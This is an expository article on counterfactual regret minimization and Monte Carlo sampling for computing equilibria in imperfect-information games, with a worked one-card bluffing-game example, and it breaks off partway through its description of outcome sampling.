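# Monte Carlo sampling of counterfactual histories for approximating equilibria in sequential games

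## Hidden-information games, equilibrium and counterfactual regret

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is an algorithm for finding good strategies in games, such as poker, where players move in turn and cannot see everything that has happened. A computer repeatedly plays both sides of the game. At every decision point it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the play it used, and on the next round it shifts towards the actions with positive totals. The average of all its strategies approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced the method in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and applied it to simplified poker games with as many as 10¹² states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. Davis, Schmid and Bowling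 (2019) recount in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* that programs building on CFR have since essentially solved one form of poker and beaten human professionals at another.

The original CFR algorithm examines every possible course of play on every iteration. Its Monte Carlo version, MCCFR, examines a random sample and corrects for what it leaves out. MCCFR's definitions, update rule and most of its proof come from the original.

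### A small bluffing game

Chance deals player 1 a card, High or Low, with equal probability. Player 1 looks at the card and either bets or checks. If player 1 checks, the game ends, and player 1 wins 1 with High or loses 1 with Low. If player 1 bets, player 2, who has not seen the card, either folds or calls. If player 2 folds, player 1 wins 1 whatever the card. If player 2 calls, the stake doubles, and player 1 wins 2 with High or loses 2 with Low. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins, which makes the game zero-sum.

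This is an old teaching example. The *Catalog of games* in Gambit, a software package for game theory, includes a one-card poker game of this kind from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook. Its one oddity, mentioned in a catalog note, is that a player who declines to bet with the high card still wins.

Game theorists write such a game as a tree and call it an extensive-form game. Each node is a history, the sequence of actions, including chance events, from the start of the game. The bluffing game has eleven histories, counting the empty one before the deal. Six are terminal histories, or finished plays: High–check, Low–check, and the four combinations of a card, a bet and player 2's reply. The formal description also specifies who acts at each unfinished history, the probability of each chance event, and the payoffs at each terminal history.

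An information set is a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 2 has one information set, containing High–bet and Low–bet. Player 1 has two, one for each card, with a single history in each. A strategy gives a probability to every action at each of a player's information sets, and those probabilities must be the same for every history in a set. Player 2's strategy is therefore one number, the probability of calling.

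CFR's standard guarantees also require perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they saw or did. Formally, any two histories in the same information set must contain the same sequence of the acting player's earlier information sets and actions. The bluffing game has perfect recall because each player acts at most once. It would lose this property if player 1 had a second decision after a call and had forgotten which card chance dealt. Davis and colleagues point out that every game people actually play has perfect recall, and that solving games without it is NP-hard.

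The reach probability $\pi^\sigma(h)$ of a history $h$ is the probability that play arrives at $h$ under a pair of strategies $\sigma$. It is the product of one factor from each player and one from chance. If both players choose every action by a coin flip, High–bet–call has reach probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8, with the factors coming from chance, player 1 and player 2. CFR separates a player's own factor, $\pi_i^\sigma(h)$, from the product of the other factors, including chance's, $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$. At High–bet–call, player 2's own factor is 1/2 and the product of the others is 1/4.

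### Equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own strategy. In the bluffing game, player 1's equilibrium strategy includes betting with High, because checking earns exactly 1 and betting earns 1 or 2.

With Low, a check loses 1. If player 2 calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns an average of $(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot(-2) = 1-3c$, which is better than checking when $c$ is below 2/3 and worse when it is above. If player 1 bluffs with probability $b$, a bet comes from High with probability $1/(1+b)$ and from Low with probability $b/(1+b)$. Calling then earns player 2 an average of $(2b-2)/(1+b)$, while folding earns −1, and the two are equal at $b = 1/3$. The only stable combination is $b = 1/3$ and $c = 2/3$. If player 1 bluffed less often, player 2 would fold to every bet, and player 1 would then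 want to bluff every time. If player 1 bluffed more often, player 2 would always call, and each bluff would lose 2, which is worse than checking.

So in equilibrium player 1 always bets with High and bets with Low one time in three, and player 2 calls two times in three. Player 1 averages 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 2 = 5/3 with High and −1 with Low, and the game is worth 1/3 to player 1. With Low, bluffing and checking both average −1, but bluffing leads player 2 to call bets made with High, which then win 2 instead of 1. Player 1 would average 0 by never bluffing against an opponent who always folds, or by always bluffing against an opponent who always calls.

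Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve the game for any ante $a$, bet $b$ and probability $P$ of the winning card. Player 1 should bluff with probability $\frac{b}{2a+b}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P}$ and player 2 should fold with probability $\frac{b}{2a+b}$. With an ante and a bet of 1 and $P = 1/2$, both probabilities are 1/3. At these stakes, player 2's folding probability does not depend on $P$ until $P$ reaches 3/4, at which point player 1 should bet every hand and player 2 should fold every time.

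Algorithms reach equilibrium only approximately, and two measures say how closely. In an ε-equilibrium neither player could gain more than ε by switching. Exploitability is the sum of what the two players could gain by each switching to a best response, the strategy that earns most against the opponent's present one. In a zero-sum game it simplifies to the sum of the two best-response values:

$$\text{expl}(\sigma) = B_1(\sigma_2) + B_2(\sigma_1)$$

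where $B_1(\sigma_2)$ is the most player 1 can earn on average against player 2's strategy $\sigma_2$, and $B_2(\sigma_1)$ is the same for player 2 against $\sigma_1$. When both players flip coins, player 1 earns 1/4. Against a coin-flipping caller player 1 could bet every hand and earn 1/2; against a coin-flipping bettor player 2 could call every bet and lose nothing. Each gains 1/4, so coin-flipping is a 1/4-equilibrium with exploitability 1/2. Some papers, including that of Davis and colleagues, halve the sum and would report 1/4. All exploitabilities computed here for the bluffing game use the full sum.

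### Counterfactual values

Algebra is enough for a game this small, but the obvious methods don't work well on larger ones. A chess program can in principle work backwards from the end of the game, because the best move in a position depends only on what can follow it. This method fails when information is hidden. Strass (2026) gives a small example in the lecture slides *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation*. Chance picks X or Y, player 1 picks left or right without seeing chance's pick, and player 2 sees chance's pick but not player 1's. Player 2's best move after X depends on what player 2 would do after Y, even though play has already ruled out that branch, because player 1 chose left or right with both branches in mind.

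Listing every complete strategy in a table and solving the table does not scale either, because a player with 1,000 information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic strategies. Linear programming on a more compact description of the game avoids this exponential growth, but *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) reports that newer iterative methods, including CFR, could solve games about four orders of magnitude larger.

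CFR splits the problem into one small learning problem per information set. For that it needs a way to score an action at one information set while everything else stays fixed, and the score is the counterfactual value:

$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{z \in Z_I} \pi^\sigma(z[I], z)\; u_i(z)\; \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I])$$

The sum runs over $Z_I$, the terminal histories that pass through information set $I$. For each history $z$, $z[I]$ is the point where it passes through $I$, $\pi^\sigma(z[I], z)$ is the probability of reaching $z$ from that point, and $u_i(z)$ is the payoff. The remaining factor is the probability that the opponent and chance lead to $z[I]$, leaving out player $i$'s own probability of getting there. The value is called counterfactual because it treats player $i$ as having tried to reach $I$. Suppose player 1 had a further decision after a bet and a call but currently never bets with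 Low. If player 1's own probability counted, that later decision would have weight zero, its regrets would stay at zero, and player 1 would never find out whether good play there might make the bluff worthwhile.

Write $v_i(\sigma, I, a)$ for the same quantity when player $i$ always takes action $a$ at $I$. The counterfactual regret of $a$ on round $t$, written $r_i^t(I,a)$, is $v_i(\sigma^t, I, a)$ minus the value of the strategy the player used on that round, $v_i(\sigma^t, I)$. Over $T$ rounds these regrets add up to

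$$R_i^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i^t(I,a)$$

Zinkevich and colleagues use a different notation that gives the same strategies. They divide the counterfactual value by the probability that the others reach $I$, multiply by that probability again when they compute the regret, and include the division by $T$ in $R$.

At player 2's first update in the bluffing game, both players choose their actions by coin flip. Chance and player 1 together reach High–bet with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and Low–bet with the same probability. Calling is worth 1/4 · (−2) + 1/4 · 2 = 0, and folding is worth 1/4 · (−1) + 1/4 · (−1) = −1/2. Choosing between them by coin flip is worth −1/4, so the regret is +1/4 for calling and −1/4 for folding. For player 1, the same arithmetic gives +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking with either card. Bluffing looks attractive at this stage because player 2 folds half the time.

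### Regret matching and the average strategy

CFR turns the accumulated regrets into a strategy by regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive total and never plays actions whose total is zero or negative. If no total is positive, it plays all actions with equal probability. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate the rule with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 more and scissors 2 more, so the player next throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then throws scissors and loses to rock, the regrets increase by 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 3 and 2, so the probabilities for the following throw are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

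The rule CFR uses comes from Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, where it is a simpler variant of the main procedure. The main procedure tracks a separate regret for each replacement of one action by another and tends to stay with the last action played. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that a player who follows the simpler variant does at least as well in the long run as with any single fixed action, whatever the other players do.

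The reason is geometric and goes back to a 1956 theorem of David Blackwell. The positive parts of a player's accumulated regrets form a vector. Regret matching plays actions in proportion to this vector's coordinates, so its dot product with the next round's regrets is zero. Because the new regrets are at right angles to the vector, Pythagoras's theorem implies that a round can raise the vector's squared length by at most the squared length of the new regrets. That is no more than $\Delta^2|A|$ for $|A|$ actions and payoffs that span a range $\Delta$. After $T$ rounds the vector's length is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, so the average regret is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$.

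One full iteration of CFR runs like this:

1. At every information set, turn the accumulated regrets into a current strategy by regret matching.
2. Walk the whole tree, multiplying reach probabilities on the way down and collecting expected payoffs on the way back up.
3. At every information set, work out the counterfactual value of each action and of the current strategy, and add the differences to the accumulated regrets.
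4. Add the current strategy to a running average, with the player's own probability of reaching the information set as its weight.

The running average is the output. In symbols it is

$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I,a) = \frac{\sum_{t} \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t} \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}$$

and the weights are there because a strategy's choice at $I$ matters only as often as the strategy gets to $I$. If a player reached $I$ with probability 0.9 on one round and went left, then reached it with probability 0.1 on the next and went right, the average strategy goes left nine times in ten. In the bluffing game neither player has an earlier move, so all the weights are 1.

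Six iterations on the bluffing game, with both players updating at the same time, give these numbers:

| Iteration | Current: player 1 bets Low | Current: player 2 calls | Average: player 1 bets Low | Average: player 2 calls | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.292 |
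| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.167 |

The current strategies change sharply between iterations. Player 1 goes from bluffing every time to never bluffing within two iterations, and player 2 keeps calling long after the bluffs have stopped, until enough regret for folding builds up to lower the calling probability to 0.4 on iteration 7. On iterations 4 to 6 the current pair has an exploitability of 0.5, no better than the coin flips of iteration 1. The average strategies improve throughout, although player 2's average calling rate is still well above 2/3. Neller and Lanctot call the strategies of individual iterations highly erratic, and *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) states that in most variants of CFR they do not converge to an equilibrium.

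### From low regret to equilibrium

Two facts connect these local totals to an equilibrium of the whole game. One concerns overall regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over all past rounds with the best single fixed strategy for the entire game. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that it is at most the sum, over the player's information sets, of the largest positive counterfactual regret at each:

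$$R_i^T \;\le\; \sum_{I} \max_a \max\left(R_i^T(I,a),\, 0\right)$$

Overall regret is the total gain a player would have made by replacing the strategies they used with the best fixed one. This gain is a sum over information sets, where each term is a weighted average of the counterfactual regrets at that set, multiplied by the probability that the fixed strategy plays towards it. Since that probability is at most 1, replacing negative regrets with zero and then dropping the multiplier can only raise the sum. Driving down the regrets at each information set independently therefore drives down overall regret too.

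The other fact, which holds only in two-player zero-sum games, is that if both players have average overall regret of at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Each player's average regret is the best-response value against the opponent's average strategy, minus what the player actually earned per round. Adding the two regrets cancels the players' actual earnings, because the game is zero-sum, and leaves the exploitability of the average strategies. The results in the table agree with this. After six iterations, player 1's accumulated regret is 5/8 and player 2's is 3/8. These sum to 1, and dividing by six rounds gives an exploitability of 0.167.

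The cancellation requires both players' regrets to refer to the same pairs of strategies. Many fast implementations break this requirement by updating the players alternately, so that player 2 responds to a strategy player 1 has only just adopted. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) noticed in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* that the published convergence proof for CFR+, a faster variant with alternating updates, had overlooked this problem. In their counterexample, each player picks 0 or 1, and the first player wins 1 from the second if both pick 1. If both players switch between 0 and 1 in step, both regrets under alternating updates are zero after every even number of rounds, but the average strategies pick 0 and 1 with equal probability and have an exploitability of 0.5.

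Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) repaired the proof in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*. They showed that with alternating updates, exploitability is at most the sum of the two average regrets minus the average amount by which player 1's updates raise player 1's payoff against the opponent's current strategy. In the counterexample, those updates lower player 1's payoff, so the subtracted term is negative and adds 0.5 to the bound. The original bound still holds for CFR and CFR+, because regret matching never moves to a strategy that does worse against the values used in the latest update. It need not hold for other low-regret methods with alternating updates.

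Adding up the regret-matching bound over all of a player's information sets gives the 2007 convergence rate of Zinkevich and colleagues:

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many iterations.

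The bound is very loose as a forecast. In the bluffing game, payoffs run from −2 to 2, and player 1 has two information sets and player 2 has one, each with two actions, so the bound on exploitability is about $17/\sqrt{T}$. No pair of strategies in this game has an exploitability above 1.5, so the bound is uninformative for the first 128 iterations. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 would take 2.88 million iterations. Lanctot and colleagues tightened the bound by replacing $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ with a constant $M_i$ that depends on the structure of the game. A player's information sets are grouped by the actions the player took to reach them, and $M_i$ is the sum of the square roots of the group sizes. Player 1's two information sets form one group, so $M_1$ is √2 instead of 2, and guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 1.87 million iterations. In general, $M_i$ lies between $\sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_i|}$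 and $|\mathcal{I}_i|$.

### The cost of walking the whole tree

The bluffing game has only eleven histories, so a few million iterations on it are quick to run. Lanctot and colleagues timed single iterations of exact CFR on four mid-sized games. One-Card Poker with a 500-card deck, which has 22.4 million histories, took 28 seconds. A pursuit game on a three-by-three grid, with 91.8 million histories, took 120 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 iterations would take two weeks. Skipping parts of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never reaches can greatly reduce the work without changing the result. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, it cut some later iterations to 5 million nodes, from 142 million on the first. However, the saving depends on players giving bad actions zero probability, and the first iteration still has to visit the whole tree.

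Two-player limit Texas hold'em is far larger, with about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states by the count of Zinkevich and colleagues. At the 800,000 histories per second that the One-Card Poker timing implies, a single walk of its tree would take some 36,000 years. Better engineering greatly reduces that time, and CFR+ eventually solved the game to within a tiny margin. But many other commonly played poker games have more states than the universe has atoms, as Davis and colleagues observe, and even one iteration is infeasible for those games. Checking the answer is also slow, because computing a best response, and with it the exploitability, conventionally takes another full walk of the tree, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

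Memory is a smaller problem because CFR stores its totals per information set, not per history, and One-Card Poker's 22.4 million histories share only about 2,000 information sets. A full walk of the tree therefore visits thousands of histories for every decision it has to improve. Zinkevich and colleagues suspected that a fraction of them would be enough. In their poker experiments, they dealt the cards at random on each iteration and walked only the part of the tree consistent with that deal. Each iteration then touched 18,496 of the simplified game's 1.65 × 10¹² states, and one processor core ran about 750 iterations a second.

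## Sampled counterfactual values and why they are right on average

In their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues sampled cards with the same probabilities as in the game itself. Lanctot and colleagues generalized this in 2009 to almost any way of choosing part of the tree, including ways that favour some plays over others. They used importance weighting, a standard correction for uneven sampling.

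### Importance weighting

Suppose a company has 100 boxes in one warehouse and 900 in another. It does not know either number and has time to count only one warehouse. It picks the small one with probability 1/4 and the large one with probability 3/4, then estimates the total by dividing its count by the probability of having picked that warehouse. The estimate is either 100 ÷ 1/4 = 400 or 900 ÷ 3/4 = 1,200. The average weighted by these probabilities is the true total, 1/4 · 400 + 3/4 · 1,200 = 1,000. The small warehouse is picked only a quarter of the time on average, so multiplying its count by four compensates for the times it is left out.

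Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true quantity. A single unbiased estimate can still be far off. The company may choose any probabilities, provided it knows them and none is zero. If it never visited the small warehouse, it would estimate 900 every time, and dividing by the probability would not correct the error.

Lanctot (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling and Regret Minimization for Equilibrium Computation and Decision-Making*, gives the general form. To estimate the average of $h(x)$ when $x$ follows a distribution $f$, one can draw $x$ from a more convenient distribution $g$ and average $h(x)\,f(x)/g(x)$. The ratio $f(x)/g(x)$, called the importance weight, is above 1 for outcomes that $g$ produces less often than $f$ would, and below 1 for those it produces more often.

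### Blocks and sampling probabilities

A counterfactual value is a sum over terminal histories, so the same correction applies to it. Lanctot and colleagues start with a family of blocks $Q_1, \dots, Q_r$. Each block is a set of terminal histories, and together the blocks cover all of them. On each iteration the algorithm picks block $Q_j$ with probability $q_j > 0$ and ignores every terminal history outside it. Blocks may overlap, so the probability of considering a particular history $z$ is the sum over the blocks that contain it:

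$$q(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in Q_j} q_j$$

Write $w(z)$ for the term that $z$ contributes to the exact counterfactual value, which is its payoff times the two probabilities that weight it. The sampled counterfactual value keeps only the terms that lie in the chosen block, and divides each by $q(z)$:

$$\tilde v_i(I) = \sum_{z \in Z_I \cap Q_j} \frac{w(z)}{q(z)}$$

If no history in the block passes through $I$, the sampled value is zero and the regrets at $I$ stay as they were.

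If a single block contains every terminal history, $q(z) = 1$ for every $z$, and the sampled counterfactual value equals the exact one. Ordinary CFR is therefore a special case of Monte Carlo CFR.

In the bluffing game, a natural choice is one block for each card, High and Low, with probability 1/2 each. At player 2's first update, the exact value of calling was 0, the sum of −1/2 from High and +1/2 from Low. If the algorithm samples High, it keeps only the −1/2 and divides it by 1/2, giving −1. If it samples Low, the result is +1. The average is 0, which matches the exact value. Dividing by 1/2 cancels the chance probability of 1/2 in the counterfactual value, as happens whenever the algorithm samples chance events at their true probabilities. An implementation can then leave out both factors.

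The sampling probabilities need not match the game's. An algorithm that sampled High with probability 4/5 would estimate −5/8 after High and +5/2 after Low, and the average would still be 4/5 · (−5/8) + 1/5 · 5/2 = 0. The blocks can also overlap. Suppose one block holds the three High plays, another holds all six plays, and each has probability 1/2. Then $q(z)$ is 1 for the High plays and 1/2 for the Low ones, and the blocks give estimates of −1/2 and +1/2 respectively, which also average to 0.

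### The proof

The average of the sampled value over the choice of block is

$$\sum_j q_j \sum_{z \in Z_I \cap Q_j} \frac{w(z)}{q(z)} \;=\; \sum_{z \in Z_I} \frac{w(z)}{q(z)} \sum_{j:\, z \in Q_j} q_j \;=\; \sum_{z \in Z_I} w(z)$$

and the last sum is the exact counterfactual value.

The first step swaps the order of summation, so the outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum runs over the blocks that contain each history. For each history $z$, the probabilities of those blocks add up to $q(z)$, which cancels the $q(z)$ in the denominator.

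The proof needs $q(z) > 0$ for that cancellation. If no block contains a history $z$, its term $w(z)$ is missing from the average. This doesn't matter if the term is zero, so $q(z)$ only has to be positive for histories that the opponent's and chance's actions could lead to. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) gives a weaker condition, that the algorithm can sample every terminal history reachable under the current strategies. That is not enough for regrets. If player 1 currently never bets with Low, then Low–bet–call is unreachable, but the regret for not bluffing still depends on its payoff.

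### Unbiased regrets, biased strategies

The sampled regret for an action is the action's estimated value minus the current strategy's estimated value, with both estimates taken from the same block. Both estimates are unbiased, and the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the sampled regret is also unbiased. MCCFR adds these sampled regrets to its running totals and applies regret matching to the totals, as CFR does with exact regrets.

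The strategy that comes out of regret matching is generally biased. Player 2's first update in the bluffing game, with one block per card, shows why:

| Card sampled | Value of calling | Value of folding | Value of current strategy | Regret for calling | Regret for folding | Next calling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1 | −1/2 | −3/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Low | +1 | −1/2 | +1/4 | +3/4 | −3/4 | 1 |
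| Average of the two | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Exact CFR | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 1 |

The values and regrets agree with exact CFR on average, but the next strategy does not. On the second iteration, exact CFR always calls, while the sampled version calls half the time on average. They differ because regret matching replaces negative totals with zero and then divides by the sum of the positive ones, and averaging before either step instead of after it can change the result. In the table, the regret for calling is three times as large after Low as after High, but regret matching ignores this difference in size and turns both into an all-or-nothing choice.

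More iterations may not close this gap. When two actions are about equally good, as calling and folding are in equilibrium, their true accumulated regrets grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The accumulated sampling errors typically grow at that rate too, so these errors can keep changing the current strategy.

MCCFR therefore plays a different sequence of strategies from CFR, even on average. It can still reach an equilibrium because the regret-matching bound holds for any sequence of bounded values, including sampled ones. Regret matching keeps the sampled regrets low, and because they are unbiased, they stay close to the true regrets of the strategies MCCFR played.

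The strategy on round $t$ depends on earlier samples, so "unbiased" here must mean that the sampled values are right on average over round $t$'s sample alone, with everything before it held fixed. Lanctot uses this in the convergence proof to show that errors from different rounds are uncorrelated and so tend to cancel.

An estimate can be unbiased in a looser sense and still fail this test. In *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) replace independent random draws at each chance event with an evenly spread sequence. They pick a random starting point on a circle, move about 0.618 of the way round at every visit, and use the point's position to determine the outcome. Each draw on its own has the correct probabilities, and over many visits the frequencies are more even than with independent draws. But each draw depends on the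 previous one. If High occupied the first half of the circle in the bluffing game, the draw after a High would be Low 76% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove that the regret estimates are unbiased if the strategies on all rounds are fixed in advance. In a real run, player 2's next strategy depends on the last card. Because the draws are not independent, that card also helps to predict the next one, which biases the estimates. Li and colleagues bound this bias at a single chance event but have no convergence guarantee for the whole method. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, final exploitability was about 25% lower than with independent draws, but in Liar's Dice they found no difference. Drawing a new starting point for each walk of the tree restores the standard guarantee, but the improvement largely disappeared when they tested a version that reset on every iteration.

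### Estimating the average strategy

A full walk of the tree updates the average strategy at every information set. A sampled walk skips most information sets, but the player still had a strategy at the skipped sets in that round, and that strategy belongs in the average.

One remedy is importance weighting again. In stochastic averaging, the algorithm divides the usual addition by the probability $q^t(I)$ that round $t$ visits the information set:

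$$s_I[a] \;\leftarrow\; s_I[a] + \frac{\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{q^t(I)}$$

Rounds without a visit add nothing, which offsets the extra weight on visits, so each round's expected addition is correct. The average strategy is each action's sum divided by the total for all actions. A ratio of unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased, but its error tends to shrink as the sums grow. However, a visit to a rarely sampled information set gets a very large weight and can dominate the sum for a long time.

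Optimistic averaging does not need the visit probabilities. It keeps a counter at each information set and multiplies each addition to the average strategy by the number of rounds since the last visit, as though the player had used the same strategy in all of them. A final pass updates the sets that the algorithm has not visited recently. Lanctot and colleagues used this method in 2009 and conceded in the accompanying technical report that it is ["not technically a correct average"]. Gibson, Lanctot and colleagues (2012) repeat the point in *Generalized Sampling and Variance in Counterfactual Regret Minimization* and use stochastic averaging instead.

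The error comes from the player's earlier decisions. In the 2009 algorithm, the strategy at an information set changes only when the algorithm visits that set, so it is correct to assume the same strategy for the skipped rounds. But the player's probability of reaching the set may have changed during those rounds, because the algorithm updated the player's strategy at earlier information sets. In the bluffing game neither player has an earlier decision, so optimistic averaging is exact.

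Optimistic averaging can fail, for example, when a player reaches an information set with probability 0.1 on each of the first nine rounds and 0.9 on the tenth. The correct total weight is 1.8. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of visiting the set, stochastic averaging gives 1.8 on average, although single runs vary widely. Optimistic averaging gives about 6.2 on average because it often applies the last round's 0.9 to rounds where the true probability was 0.1.

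Lanctot also describes an exact method, lazy-weighted averaging. When a walk skips an action, the algorithm stores the weight it should have sent to later information sets, then sends the accumulated weight the next time it samples that action. This can increase memory use by half, since every action at every information set needs a third stored number besides its regret and strategy sum.

Lanctot compared the three averaging methods on a dice-bidding game called Bluff and a six-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, sampling one complete play at a time. Stochastic averaging converged fastest in both games, though only slightly faster than optimistic averaging. The exact method was also slower than optimistic averaging in Goofspiel. Lanctot's tentative explanation for the exact method's slower convergence is that the two approximate methods can give more weight to recent strategies,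 which are usually better than early ones. Lanctot recommends stochastic averaging, which also needs less memory and no final pass.

The timing of these additions also matters. MCCFR usually walks the tree once for each player on every iteration, updating that player's regrets. In the algorithm of Gibson and colleagues, each walk samples the opponent's actions from the opponent's current strategy, so it cannot reach information sets that this strategy never leads to. Skipping them is correct for the regrets, which are weighted by the probability that the opponent and chance lead there, in this case zero. But it is wrong for the average strategy, which is weighted by the player's own reach probability, and that may be positive.

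Suppose player 1 in the bluffing game currently checks with both cards. Player 2's own walk then never reaches the decision to call or fold, but player 2's calling probability on that round should still enter the average with full weight. Player 1's walk can reach that decision because it can include a bet even when the current strategy never makes one.

For this reason Gibson and colleagues update each player's average strategy during the opponent's walk. That walk samples the player's actions from the player's current strategy, so the player's choices prevent it from reaching an information set only if the strategy never leads there, and such sets add nothing to the average. If the walk explores all of the opponent's actions, the update is also simpler. The player's reach probability appears in both the weight and the probability of the visit, so it cancels. Chance's factor is the same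 on every iteration and drops out when the algorithm normalizes the sums, so the algorithm can add the current strategy at each visit without weighting it. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which replaces the stored tables with neural networks, also collects its strategy samples during the opponent's walk, but it gives later iterations more weight.

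## Choosing which histories to sample

MCCFR's estimates are correct on average for almost any choice of blocks, so the choices differ mainly in how long an iteration takes and how noisy its estimates are. The game tree has three kinds of node: chance events, the opponent's decisions, and the decisions of the player whose regrets the algorithm is updating. At each kind, the algorithm can follow every branch or sample one at random. Sampling one branch shortens each iteration but makes its estimates noisier.

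### Chance sampling

Chance sampling, which Zinkevich and colleagues used in their poker experiments, samples one outcome for every chance event and follows every action of both players. In poker, the algorithm deals all the private and public cards once, then walks through all the betting that could follow. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) describes what the algorithm tracks during this walk. On the way down, it carries each player's probability of playing to the current history. On the way back up, it returns the sampled counterfactual value. At each of the updating player's decisions, it compares the values of the actions and updates the regrets.

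Chance's probabilities cancel, as in the earlier example with one block per card, but the opponent's probabilities remain because the walk follows all of the opponent's actions and weights each by its probability.

How much time chance sampling saves depends on how much of the tree's branching comes from chance. If a game opens with its only chance event, and the four outcomes lead to equally large subtrees, an iteration takes about a quarter as long as a full walk, as Lanctot notes. In the bluffing game, a sampled walk visits six histories instead of eleven. In a game without chance events, chance sampling is the same as ordinary CFR.

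It is also slow when the players have many decisions, because it follows all of them. Gibson (2014), in *Regret Minimization in Games*, lists this as one of the main problems with the University of Alberta's 2009 programs for three-player Texas hold'em, which won their events in that year's computer poker competition. For each sampled deal, the algorithm still had to go through every betting sequence of the three players.

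### External sampling

Lanctot and colleagues introduced external sampling in 2009. It draws everything outside the updating player's control, meaning both chance events and the opponent's actions. The algorithm walks the tree once for each player, following these rules:

1. At a terminal history, return the updating player's payoff.
2. At a chance event, draw one outcome with the game's own probabilities and continue from there.
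3. At an opponent's decision, draw one action from the opponent's current strategy and continue from there.
4. At the updating player's own decision, walk down every action in turn. Average the returned values using the current strategy's probabilities, add the difference between each action's value and this average to that action's regret, and return the average.

The probability of considering a terminal history is then exactly the opponent's and chance's contribution to reaching it, $q(z) = \pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)$. Dividing by it removes those factors from the counterfactual value:

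$$\frac{\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I])\;\pi^\sigma(z[I], z)\;u_i(z)}{\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)} \;=\; \pi_i^\sigma(z[I], z)\;u_i(z)$$

Only the updating player's later choices remain, and step 4 averages over them. The algorithm does not need to pass reach probabilities down the tree.

The regret formula that Lanctot and colleagues printed in 2009 is wrong because it leaves out the values of the other actions. In the bluffing game, it would give player 2 an average regret of 0 for calling, instead of 1/4. Lanctot gives the correct version, which matches step 4.

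Formally, each block belongs to one complete deterministic plan for the opponent and chance, and contains every play consistent with that plan. The opponent must therefore take the same action at every history in an information set. Poker meets this requirement automatically. Players hide only their cards, so a walk never reaches the same opponent information set twice. In games where players also hide their moves, a walk can return to an information set, so the algorithm must store the action it drew on the first visit and reuse it.

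External sampling visits about $\sqrt{|H|}$ histories per iteration in a balanced game, where $|H|$ is the total number of histories. Suppose two players take turns, each makes $d$ decisions, and every decision offers $b$ actions. The full tree has $b^{2d}$ finished plays. External sampling branches only at one player's decisions and samples the other's, so each walk reaches $b^d$ finished plays, the square root of the total. With three actions and ten decisions each, it reaches 59,049 plays out of about 3.5 billion. The walk also samples chance events, which reduces the fraction further. In an unbalanced game where player 1 makes nearly all the decisions, player 1's walk covers nearly the whole tree.

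### Outcome sampling

Outcome sampling, also from the 2009 paper, draws at every node, so each block is a single complete play. The updating player needs a separate sampling strategy that gives every action some probability, because the current strategy may have dropped an action whose regret still needs updating. In its usual form, an iteration for one player runs like this:

1. Start at the root and draw one action at each node until the game ends. Use the game's probabilities for chance, the current strategy for the opponent, and the sampling strategy for the updating player. Multiply these probabilities together to get $q(z)$.
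2. Divide the payoff by $q(z)$.
3. Go back up the path. At each of the updating player's information sets, estimate the value of the action that the play took, and set the value of every other action to zero.
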